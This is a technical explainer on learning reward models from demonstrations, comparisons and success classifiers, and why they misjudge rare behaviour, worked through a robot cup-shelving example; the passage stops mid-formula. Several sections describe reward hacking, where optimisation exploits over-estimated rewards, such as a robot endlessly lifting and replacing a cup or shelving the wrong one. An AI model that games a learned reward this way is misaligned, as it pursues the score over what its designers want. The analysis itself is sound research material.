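# Learning reward models from few demonstrations, and why they misjudge rare behaviour

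## Reward models, demonstrations and rare behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, by scoring its behaviour with a reward function and adjusting the agent to raise the score. For many tasks nobody can write that function down, so engineers fit one, called a *reward model*, to data such as recordings of an expert at work, pictures of the finished job, or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. These data usually cover only a small part of what the agent could do. The model also scores behaviour the data don't cover, and those scores can be badly wrong.

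*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard basic vocabulary in textbook form. A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, this could be the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, or just the current camera image. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *rollout* is one execution of the policy, which produces one trajectory. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task.

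At each step the reward function turns the state and the action into a number. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces. One large family of methods runs the policy, adds up the reward of each rollout, and makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The designer's wishes enter this process only through the reward, so if the reward scores some behaviour wrongly, training will encourage or discourage that behaviour wrongly.

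It is important to distinguish the true reward from the learned reward, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) does formally. The *true reward* scores behaviour as the designer wants it scored, but the learner does not have it. The *learned reward* is the output of the reward model, and it replaces the true reward during training.

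It is often hard to write down the true reward for a task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain the difficulty for robots that work from camera images. A hand-written reward for "the book is on the shelf" has to find the book and the shelf in the pixels first, which means building the perception system that learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers have used extra sensors instead, such as thermal cameras to track fluids and accelerometers to tell whether a door is open, but each new task needs new equipment. A person who could never write the program can often see at once whether the book is on the shelf, but it is impractical to ask them about every state, because a typical training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands. So people supply a few examples or judgements, and a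 model has to generalise from them. Language models raise the same problem. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, lists helpfulness and safety among the qualities that such models score, and nobody has a formula for helpfulness.

### Four ways of learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations, meaning one under which the expert's expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a road's speed limit and number of stop signs for a car crossing a city, the weights w must satisfy w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(other policy), where μ is the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average. Many different rewards meet this condition, so every algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. Most algorithms work in a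 loop, as Gammelli and colleagues describe: adjust the reward to fit the expert better, train a policy on the new reward, and repeat. The demonstrations serve as positive evidence, but nobody labels any behaviour as bad. Instead, the algorithm treats the rest of the agent's possible behaviour as negative evidence, in practice the trajectories it has generated so far. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a version in which a neural network assigns low cost (reward with the sign flipped) to demonstrations and higher cost to other trajectories.

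Instead of searching for an explanation of the expert's behaviour, adversarial imitation takes its reward from a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version. The agent acts with its current policy, the discriminator trains on state-action pairs from the expert and the agent, the policy is updated towards behaviour that looks more like the expert's, and the cycle repeats. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. One common reward, given in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), is −log(1 − D), which is close to zero when D is near 0 and grows without limit as D approaches 1. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, with high D for the agent. Most modern implementations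 have swapped the classes, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), so some papers may write D where others write 1 − D.) The demonstrations are again the positive evidence, and everything the agent does is negative evidence, including any rollout in which it happens to do the task correctly.

A success classifier needs less from the expert. Its positive examples are *success examples*, which are single end states in which the task is done, such as a photograph of a book on a shelf. The classifier estimates the probability that a state is a success, and the reward is either the logarithm of that probability or a cut-off version of it. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method for assembly work, uses the cut-off and sets the reward to 1 when the classifier's score for the camera image exceeds 0.85, and to 0 otherwise. The practical advantage of the logarithm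 is that it often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal.

Success classifiers differ most in where their negative examples come from. *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021), which asks whether about five demonstrations can be enough, labels every state in a demonstration as success or non-success. Other classifiers contrast successes with random states. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), Fu, Singh and colleagues proposed a method that needs only samples of the desired goal states. As *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, describes the procedure, every state that the policy visits is added to the training set with a negative label, and the classifier is updated after each round. A success classifier trained this way closely resembles an adversarial discriminator, and *Replacing Rewards with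 Examples* (2021) treats adversarial imitation as repeatedly learning a success classifier. The method also needs a lot of data, usually around 50,000 goal examples when the observations are images, according to Singh and colleagues.

Human comparisons and ratings drop the requirement that anyone demonstrate the task. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model then has to predict these choices. If R(A) is the learned reward summed over clip A, the assumed probability that the person prefers A to B is

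exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores predicts which clip is preferred, much as the difference between two Elo ratings predicts who wins a chess game. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, as in *PrefMoE* (2026). For language models, the comparison is between two answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected.

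In a comparison, the preferred clip is positive evidence and the other clip negative, but only relative to each other. A rejected clip may show a good attempt that lost to a better one, and early in training the preferred clip may show the less bad of two failures. Ratings avoid this by giving each state or trajectory a number, where high is positive evidence and low is negative, and the model is trained by regression on those numbers. Recent systems mix types of feedback. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, predicts progress and success for each frame of a video and also which of two videos shows the task done better, which lets it train on failed attempts. All these labels take human effort. Singh and colleagues count about a thousand human queries in the 2017 comparison experiments, which ran in simulation, compared with 50 to 75 yes-or-no questions in their own experiments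 on real robots.

### Coverage, and two meanings of rare

*Coverage* is the part of possible behaviour that the reward model's training data contain. Xu and Denil observe in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) that human supervision is expensive, so it often covers only a fraction of the states, and that the learned reward may have large errors in the rest.

The behaviour a dataset covers depends on who produced it. Demonstrations cover what an expert does, which leaves out nearly every way of failing. Comparison data cover what the agent does. In the procedure that *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) follows, the clips come from the current policy, which starts out random, so coverage changes as the agent trains. For success classifiers with a fixed training set, Singh and colleagues argue that the negative examples must span the entire state space to keep an agent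 from exploiting the classifier. This isn't feasible when the states are camera images.

*Rare behaviour* is behaviour that has low probability in the reward model's training data. It may be good or bad, and the agent may behave that way often.

Suppose a robot must put the red cup on a shelf, and there is another cup on the table. Every rollout ends in one of four outcomes. The robot may succeed in the usual way, such as by lifting the red cup by its handle, or in an unusual way, such as by gripping it at the rim. It may also put the wrong cup on the shelf or achieve nothing. The true reward is 1 for either kind of success and 0 otherwise. The table gives the frequency of each outcome for the expert and for the *initial policy*, the robot's policy before any optimisation against the learned reward.

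| Outcome | Expert | Initial policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success | 98% | 5% | 1 |
| Unusual success | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Wrong cup | 0% | 4% | 0 |
| Nothing achieved | 0% | 90% | 0 |

When a reward model's data are the expert's demonstrations, they include many examples of success of the usual kind, which the robot rarely achieves. They include no examples of achieving nothing, which the robot does nine times out of ten. In principle, these two outcomes cause little trouble, because a small sample of the robot's rollouts would supply plenty of failures.

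The problem is in the other two rows. Unusual success and the wrong cup are both rare or absent in the demonstrations and rare for the initial policy, so frequency alone can't distinguish the behaviour the designer wants from the mistake. A reward model that gives everything unfamiliar a low score will penalise the robot for gripping the rim, while one that tends to score unfamiliar behaviour highly may reward it for shelving the wrong cup. To do better, the model needs some information about what the behaviour achieves, beyond how often it occurs.

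In adversarial imitation, the discriminator also trains on the robot's own rollouts, so its training data covers failures thoroughly, including the wrong cup, which is correctly labelled negative. But unusual successes are labelled positive when the expert produces them and negative when the robot does.

The frequencies in the robot's column also go out of date quickly. A set of demonstrations stays the same unless somebody adds to it, whereas training is meant to change the policy. An outcome that occurs 4% of the time before optimisation may be much more or less common afterwards, depending on how much reward the learned model assigns to it.

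### Under-estimation and over-estimation

*Reward under-estimation* means that a learned reward scores a behaviour lower than the true reward does, and *reward over-estimation* means that it scores the behaviour higher. When success is yes-or-no, over-estimation is a false positive, in which the model counts a failure as a success. Both definitions assume that the learned and true rewards share a scale. In the cup example, a classifier's probability of success can be compared directly with a true reward of 0 or 1. A reward learned from comparisons is harder to put on the same scale as the true reward, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so the sensible test is whether the model ranks behaviours in the right order.

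Xu and Denil find mostly under-estimation in adversarial imitation. The discriminator can separate the expert from the agent by features irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, and then the reward is low whatever the agent does. They find mostly over-estimation in models trained on ratings, in states far from any that a person has rated. These are tendencies, and the definitions of the two errors don't depend on the method.

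These errors also have different consequences. If the model under-estimates the reward for unusual successes, the robot loses one legitimate way of doing the job, which may hardly matter while the handle is within reach but may matter a lot when the handle faces the wall. If the model under-estimates usual successes too, the robot has almost nothing to learn from. Over-estimation is more dangerous because training steers the policy towards the over-estimated behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded by a classifier is trained to reach states with a high predicted chance of success, so it ends up exploiting false positives. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the learned reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour.

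One model can easily make both errors at once. If the demonstrations show a red cup being lifted by its handle and set on a shelf, a robot that does the same with the wrong cup matches them in nearly everything except the cup's colour, while a robot that grips the red cup at the rim differs from them as soon as it touches the cup. A reward model that scores behaviour by its overall resemblance to the demonstrations will give the robot with the wrong cup the higher score.

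## What a few demonstrations leave undetermined

A reward model can fit its demonstrations perfectly and still rank the wrong cup above a rim grip, for two reasons. The first is a statistical problem, which more demonstrations can reduce, because a handful of them omits some of what the expert does. The second problem is structural. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, so more demonstrations do not help, and even someone who knew exactly how the expert behaves could not work out the reward.

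### Behaviour missing from the sample

Suppose a behaviour turns up in a share p of the expert's demonstrations, and the demonstrations are independent of each other. One demonstration lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

In the cup example, the expert succeeds in the unusual way 2% of the time. Ten demonstrations therefore contain no unusual success with probability 0.98¹⁰, which is 82%. Fifty demonstrations still miss it 36% of the time. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the formula round to find how many samples keep the chance of a miss below δ:

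n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p))

With p = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this gives 149 demonstrations. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/p.

This calculation is optimistic. A person who records ten demonstrations in one afternoon will probably repeat the same grip, so the demonstrations won't be independent. "Unusual success" may also cover many different behaviours. If the 2% consists of twenty techniques at 0.1% each, it takes 2,995 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular one. When a small sample does include a rare behaviour, it overstates how common that behaviour is. Ten demonstrations contain exactly one unusual success 17% of the time, which makes unusual successes seem five times as common as they are.

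A behaviour can be rare for two reasons. The expert may face the same scene every time but happen to grip the rim in one attempt out of fifty. Or the handle may face the wall in one scene out of fifty, and the expert always grips the rim there. In the second case, the rim grip is the expert's normal behaviour in a rare state, so a dataset with no rim grips contains no data about that state.

### Many rewards for one expert

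Suppose the expert's policy is known exactly. The *feasible reward set* is the set of all rewards under which that policy is optimal. To test whether a reward belongs to it, let V(s) be the expected return from following the expert's policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy from then on. The reward is feasible if Q(s, a) − V(s) ≤ 0 for every state and action, which means that no single departure from the expert's policy would increase the expected return.

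A reward of zero everywhere gives every policy a return of zero, so the expert's policy ties for the best. This reward is therefore consistent with any expert's behaviour, but it is useless for training.

In the cup example, we can treat each outcome as a single choice. An optimal expert who sometimes succeeds in the usual way and sometimes in the unusual way (the rim grip) must then value both equally, so every feasible reward gives both the same score. Metelli and colleagues point out that it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. The wrong cup, however, may have any score up to and including that of a success. Perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour is therefore enough to establish that the two successes score equally, but not that the wrong cup scores lower. If the ten demonstrations happen to include no unusual success, they don't establish even the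 first point, because the expert then seems never to use the rim grip or choose the wrong cup.

Some of this freedom comes from *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one moment to another without changing which policy is best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 at the end of the task. Skalse and colleagues define the shaped reward for a move from s to s′ as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

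Suppose a robot has only two states, "cup on the table" and "cup in the gripper", and its task ends when the cup is on the shelf. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 1 for the gripper state and 0 for the table state.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, cup on the table | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the cup | 0 | 0.9 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | −1 |
| Put it on the shelf | 1 | 0 |

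Lifting the cup and then shelving it has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Lifting the cup and putting it back has a return of zero under both. The robot gains the potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so all trajectories from the same start rank in the same order under both rewards. But anyone who read the right-hand column as what the designer wants would conclude that the goal is to lift cups and that the shelf doesn't matter.

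Metelli and colleagues give a formula that generates every feasible reward for a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting:

r(s, a) = V(s) − (average V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

The shaping term, V, can be any function of the state and the time step. The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for actions the expert never takes. Since that number can be zero, the wrong cup can score as high as success under this formula.

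Shaping does no harm as long as the robot stays in the environment where the reward was learned and optimises it fully, but it can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose the reward model has learned the right-hand column as rewards for attempting each action, and the gripper wears out so that half of its attempts to lift the cup fail. The robot now receives 0.9 for every attempt, successful or not. Its best policy under the learned reward is to lift the cup, put it back and lift it again forever. This policy has an expected return of 3.10 under the learned reward, compared with 1.64 for shelving the cup as soon as it can, but its true return is zero. Rewards that explain the same expert can lead to different policies in a new environment, which is the problem behind Lazzati and Metelli's (2025) *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

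### States the expert never reaches

Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the expert never enters. However, if a reward makes one of these states very attractive, the actions leading into it may need a reward low enough to keep the expert's choice optimal.

Suppose a candidate reward makes the state "wrong cup in the gripper", which the expert never enters, worth 100. In the two-state example, the correct course of action is worth 0.9 from the table. Picking up the wrong cup must not be worth more, so its immediate reward r has to satisfy r + 0.9 × 100 ≤ 0.9, which means r can be at most −89.1. With that penalty, the candidate is fully consistent with the expert's behaviour. But a rollout that begins with the wrong cup already in the gripper never incurs the penalty, and the robot then does whatever achieves the arbitrary value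 of 100.

### The cost of pinning down the whole set

Metelli and colleagues also ask how much data it takes to estimate the feasible set accurately. Their answer is a *minimax lower bound*, meaning that for every algorithm which reliably reaches the required accuracy, there is some problem on which it needs at least this many samples on average. If the environment works the same way at every time step, the bound is

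τ ≥ (1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

Here τ is the expected number of samples, H the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The permitted error is ε. Every reward in the true set must lie within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and the other way round, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The last symbol, δ, is the permitted probability of missing that accuracy. The bound holds when δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. (If the environment may work differently at each step, H² becomes H³ and the constant 1/1024.)

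For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 13,400 samples. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the bound. The bound is nearly tight, since an algorithm that samples every state, action and step equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors.

The learner collects these samples by choosing any state and action and seeing where the action leads, which it could not do with demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it needs the samples only to learn how the environment works. When the policy is unknown, Metelli and colleagues add a second bound, S log(1/δ) / (4 log(1/(1 − p))), where p is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert takes any action. This is the missing-behaviour calculation multiplied by a quarter of the number of states. With 10 states, p = 0.02 and δ =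 0.05, the bound is about 371 observations of the expert. Learning from real demonstrators is harder still, because they choose which states to visit.

The theorem covers the worst case for a finite list of S states, where knowing about one state gives no information about another. It doesn't imply that a deep network needs as many samples as there are possible camera images. A neural network relies on similar images deserving similar rewards, and if they do, it can learn from far fewer examples. The bound doesn't show that they do, and it gives no guarantee for a network trained on fewer examples.

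Not every kind of structure helps. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, an assumption that often makes ordinary reinforcement learning tractable. It proves that learning the feasible set can still require at least S queries to the expert, where S is the number of states. In the paper's construction, an action a₁ has the same unknown reward in every state, and the alternative has a reward of zero. If the expert takes a₁ everywhere, its reward can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the alternative in just one state, both actions must have a reward of zero. A learner that has left one state unchecked can't distinguish these cases.

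A deep network, though, outputs one reward rather than the whole feasible set. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee for the set relates to guarantees for a single reward chosen from it.

### Imperfect and multiple demonstrators

Additional demonstrators can narrow the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations if they behave differently from the first. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one and assume a known upper limit ξ on how much worse each of them is. In their two-state example, the optimal expert takes action A₁, which implies r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). A second demonstrator takes A₂ and is at most ξ worse, which adds the constraint r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ. The limit constrains only actions that the imperfect demonstrator takes and the optimal one doesn't.

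Limiting how much worse a second demonstrator can be than the expert can help constrain the reward for unusual successes. If the second person always grips the red cup at the rim and is at most 0.1 worse than the expert, the reward for the rim grip must be within 0.1 of the reward for the handle grip, even if the expert never uses the rim. But such a limit can't force the reward for the wrong cup down, because a reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies every limit of this kind.

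In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on its suboptimality, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Imperfect behaviour can still rule out a reward. Suppose a person shelves the red cup 60% of the time and the wrong cup 40% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.4. A reward of 1 for the wrong cup and 0 for the red one would make this person 0.6 worse than the best policy, so the method discards it. If the reward for the wrong cup were 0.6 instead, the person would be only 0.36 worse, so the method would keep that reward even though it still favours the wrong cup.

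Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of surviving rewards or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared limit is below α/N, where α is the share of their time spent on previously unvisited state-action pairs and N is the number of pairs already visited. With α = 0.1 and N = 50, guaranteeing this requires a limit below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The paper also bounds how suboptimal the true optimal policy can look under any surviving reward. One version of the bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally. The other doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to exclude it.

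That second guarantee is more surprising, but much of the difficulty now lies in setting the declared limits. Loose limits exclude little, while overly strict ones may exclude the true reward. Even complete success would recover only the feasible set of an optimal expert. That set still includes a constant reward, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge before proposing ways to choose among the remaining rewards. Lazzati and colleagues also consider a lower limit, which specifies that a demonstrator is *at least* some amount worse than optimal. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which all demonstrators are equally good, and it can make the wrong cup score below success. Setting a lower limit also requires someone to judge that a demonstration was bad.

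Another possibility is to watch experts who share a reward but work under different conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the behaviour of two experts in different environments, or with different discount factors, can identify the reward up to an added constant. The environments must differ enough for a matrix built from their transition probabilities to have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The result assumes both experts maximise reward plus a known bonus for varied behaviour. No number of experts is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. A reward for sunny days would affect all policies equally, so no behaviour could reveal it.

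### What fills the gap

These results support a short argument.

1. A few demonstrations leave some of the expert's behaviour unseen, and many rewards would fit even complete knowledge of it.
2. Those rewards can disagree about behaviour outside the demonstrations.
3. A reward model nevertheless gives every behaviour one definite score.
4. So wherever the fitting rewards disagree, the score depends on the model's built-in assumptions.

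A reward-learning algorithm's built-in assumptions include the shape of the network, the features it receives, the penalty that keeps its weights small, and the theory of how experts behave. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when engineers carry a learned reward over to an environment with very different reachable states, the reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some explanations over others.

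The same expert behaviour can imply different rewards for a rim grip, depending on what we assume about the expert. If the expert is optimal, the two kinds of success must have equal rewards, as above. Rolland and colleagues instead assume that the expert also values variety, with weight λ. In a one-step task, the reward of an action is then λ log π(a) plus a constant, where π(a) is the probability that the expert takes it. The usual success therefore scores λ log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9λ, more than the unusual one, although the true reward is the same for both. The reward model underestimates the unusual success *because* it is rare.

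It is hard to find a neutral assumption about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli find that the seemingly modest assumption that every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely makes some expert policies more probable than others before anybody has seen a demonstration. The demonstrations also don't determine how to handle the set of rewards that fit them. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into those that pick any feasible reward without guarding against a bad choice, those that prepare for the worst one (the idea behind planning against a set of candidate rewards), and those that average over the set.

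A learned reward may still be correct for behaviour that the demonstrations don't show. A network that has seen millions of photographs may correctly treat a red cup held by its rim as the same object as a red cup held by its handle. But its score for the rim grip is right only because that assumption suits the task, and ten more demonstrations with the handle grip would not test the assumption.

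### Whether the true reward is needed at all

Engineers who want a robot to shelve cups may not need to know the true reward. In the cup example, a robot that always lifts the red cup by its handle earns the full true reward, even if it has never seen a rim grip. Skalse and colleagues agree that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, turn this objection into a theorem. They consider questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem with millions of differently worded solutions. The learner sees one correct answer to each of m questions and has to do nearly as well as the demonstrator on new questions from the same source. It assumes only that the true reward belongs to a known class of candidate rewards. If the demonstrator is always right, the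 learner's shortfall is of the order of

log(number of candidate rewards) / m

The number of correct answers doesn't appear in the formula. The learner doesn't have to identify the reward or reproduce how often the demonstrator gives each kind of answer. The paper shows that standard likelihood training, which fits those frequencies, can fail in this setting. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 140 demonstrations, the ratio is about 5%, ignoring constant factors.

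With few demonstrations, the theorem is useful only if someone has already greatly narrowed the class of candidate reward models. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting 32 bits for each parameter of a neural reward model. By that count, a model with a million parameters would need tens of millions of demonstrations before the formula gave any guarantee.

Reward compatibility supports the objection in another way. Lazzati and colleagues measure how badly a reward r fits an expert by the expert's shortfall under it:

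misfit(r) = best achievable return under r − expert's return under r

Feasible rewards have a misfit of zero. In the paper's example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a misfit of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a misfit of 1. Both rewards are outside the feasible set, although the first fits the expert's choice almost perfectly. Tolerating a small misfit makes learning much more efficient. In the linear environments described above, the number of samples needed to learn how the environment works then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

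But a small misfit does not make a learned reward safe to optimise. In the cup example, suppose the learned reward gives 1 to usual success, 1.01 to shelving the wrong cup, and 0 to unusual success and to achieving nothing. The best achievable return is 1.01 and the expert's is 0.98, so the misfit is only 0.03. Yet the policy that maximises this reward shelves the wrong cup every time and earns a true reward of zero. An all-zero reward has no misfit at all, because every policy earns the same return under it.

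The objection holds for methods that aim directly at the demonstrator's performance, such as Joshi and colleagues', but not for a policy trained to maximise whichever reward happened to fit the demonstrations. It also assumes that the robot meets the same mix of scenes as the expert. If the handle faces the wall in one scene out of fifty, a robot that can grip only the handle loses at most 2% of its successes. If moving the table makes the handle face the wall half the time, the same robot fails half the time. Further training could teach it to grip the rim, but only with a reward that scores rim grips correctly.

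## Why most behaviour receives almost no reward

In adversarial imitation, the reward for a rim grip comes from a discriminator, whose training doesn't depend on whether the red cup reached the shelf. A short calculation gives the score a perfect discriminator would assign. A neural network trained on only ten demonstrations assigns worse scores.

### The ideal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from the expert and the agent. The expert produces a behaviour x with probability p_expert(x), and the agent produces it with probability p_agent(x). D(x) is the estimated probability that x came from the expert. Training maximises the average log-probability of the correct label, to which x contributes

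p_expert(x) log D(x) + p_agent(x) log(1 − D(x))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, so p_expert(x)/D(x) = p_agent(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D(x) = p_expert(x) / (p_expert(x) + p_agent(x))

This formula only compares how often the expert and the agent each do the same thing, and doesn't include the true reward. The table shows its values for the cup example, first with the robot's initial policy and then with a later policy that always shelves the red cup but grips it at the rim half the time.

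| Outcome | True reward | D, initial policy | D, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success | 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Unusual success | 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Wrong cup | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Nothing achieved | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At first, the ideal discriminator scores both kinds of success far above both kinds of failure, although it scores the unusual kind of success lower than it should. The later policy earns the full true reward, but D for its rim grips has dropped to 0.02/0.52, or 0.04, because the robot now uses the rim much more often than the expert does. That score is right if the aim is to copy the expert's habits, but it severely underestimates the reward if the aim is to get the cup onto the shelf.

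### From the ideal discriminator to a fitted one

The value of 0.67 for an unusual success depends on knowing that the expert grips the rim 2% of the time. Ten demonstrations will probably contain no rim grips, which makes the expert's frequency in the training data zero. Any rim grip in the robot's rollouts then pushes the fitted value towards 0, the same value as for the wrong cup. If the robot's rollouts contain no rim grips either, the formula gives 0/0 and the score depends on how the network generalises.

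Usual successes can lose their score too. The value of 0.95 depends on the discriminator treating all handle grips as one behaviour, but no two camera images are identical, and a sufficiently flexible network can tell every frame of the demonstrations from every frame of the robot's rollouts. Let z be the network's raw output, with D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss on a robot frame is −log(1 − D) = log(1 + eᶻ), which keeps falling as z falls. D is 0.12 at z = −2, 0.007 at z = −5 and 0.00005 at z = −10. Only a similar-looking expert frame would raise the output again. If the network can separate the two sets perfectly, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights, and continued training drives D towards 1 on every demonstration and towards 0 on everything the robot does.

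The labels also get worse as the robot improves, because more of the rollouts labelled as negative are successes. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this effect in BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, without showing that reward to the agent. Adversarial imitation without this filter failed on all four levels they tested, and filtering reduced the experience the agent needed at least tenfold. The filter changes only which episodes count as negative, so this is good evidence that the labels cause much of the problem. It isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly.

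Once the robot behaves like the expert, the discriminator can distinguish them only by irrelevant differences. Xu and Denil's example was lighting. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports a subtler case, using simulated robot arms with camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Standard adversarial imitation was acceptable at lifting a red cube, but failed when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks, one of each. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration.

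Two further checks support this explanation. In the first, the researchers started the robot's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the positions no longer distinguished robot from expert, and the robot performed much better. In the second, they collected 25 new demonstrations from a human expert. The discriminator scored these below 0.5, classifying them as the robot's work, while its scores for the demonstrations it was trained on approached 1.

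Żołna and colleagues proposed a remedy called TRAIL, which takes the first ten frames of expert and robot episodes, before either has done much of the task, and penalises the discriminator for telling them apart better than chance. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for a baseline that just stops episodes once the robot seems to be succeeding. Both methods also trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images. Without those distortions, TRAIL's score fell to about 10, so removing one kind of irrelevant cue hadn't solved memorisation.

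*SeMAIL* (2023) found the same failure when the expert and the agent controlled the same simulated cheetah in front of different, irrelevant videos. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the whole image, and its discriminator gave the agent's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's. SeMAIL separated the cheetah's body from the background, and its discriminator gave a probability of about 0.5, which is what an ideal discriminator gives when the agent and expert behave alike.

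The construction is still used outside robotics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that trains a reward estimator to distinguish expert demonstrations from a language model's own outputs, so even the model's correct answers become negative examples.

### Low, flat and sparse rewards

A small D affects training differently depending on the formula that turns it into a reward. The two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

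| D | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 | −0.05 |
| 0.67 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |

Suppose a nearly collapsed discriminator gives the rim grip a D of 0.01 and the wrong cup 0.001. Under −log(1 − D), their rewards differ by only 0.009, while the usual success receives 3.0. Under log D, they differ by 2.3. When D is small, log D is almost equal to the raw output z, so it preserves differences that −log(1 − D) shrinks. It also preserves differences in lighting if the discriminator has learned to recognise them.

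Implementations often limit the reward to keep training stable. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives the bounded form −log(max(ε, 1 − D)), which lies between 0 and log(1/ε). If engineers put a similar floor under D in log D, every behaviour with D below the floor gets the same reward.

A low reward does no harm by itself. Replace a reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, and let every episode last T steps. The new return is

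a × (old return) + b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

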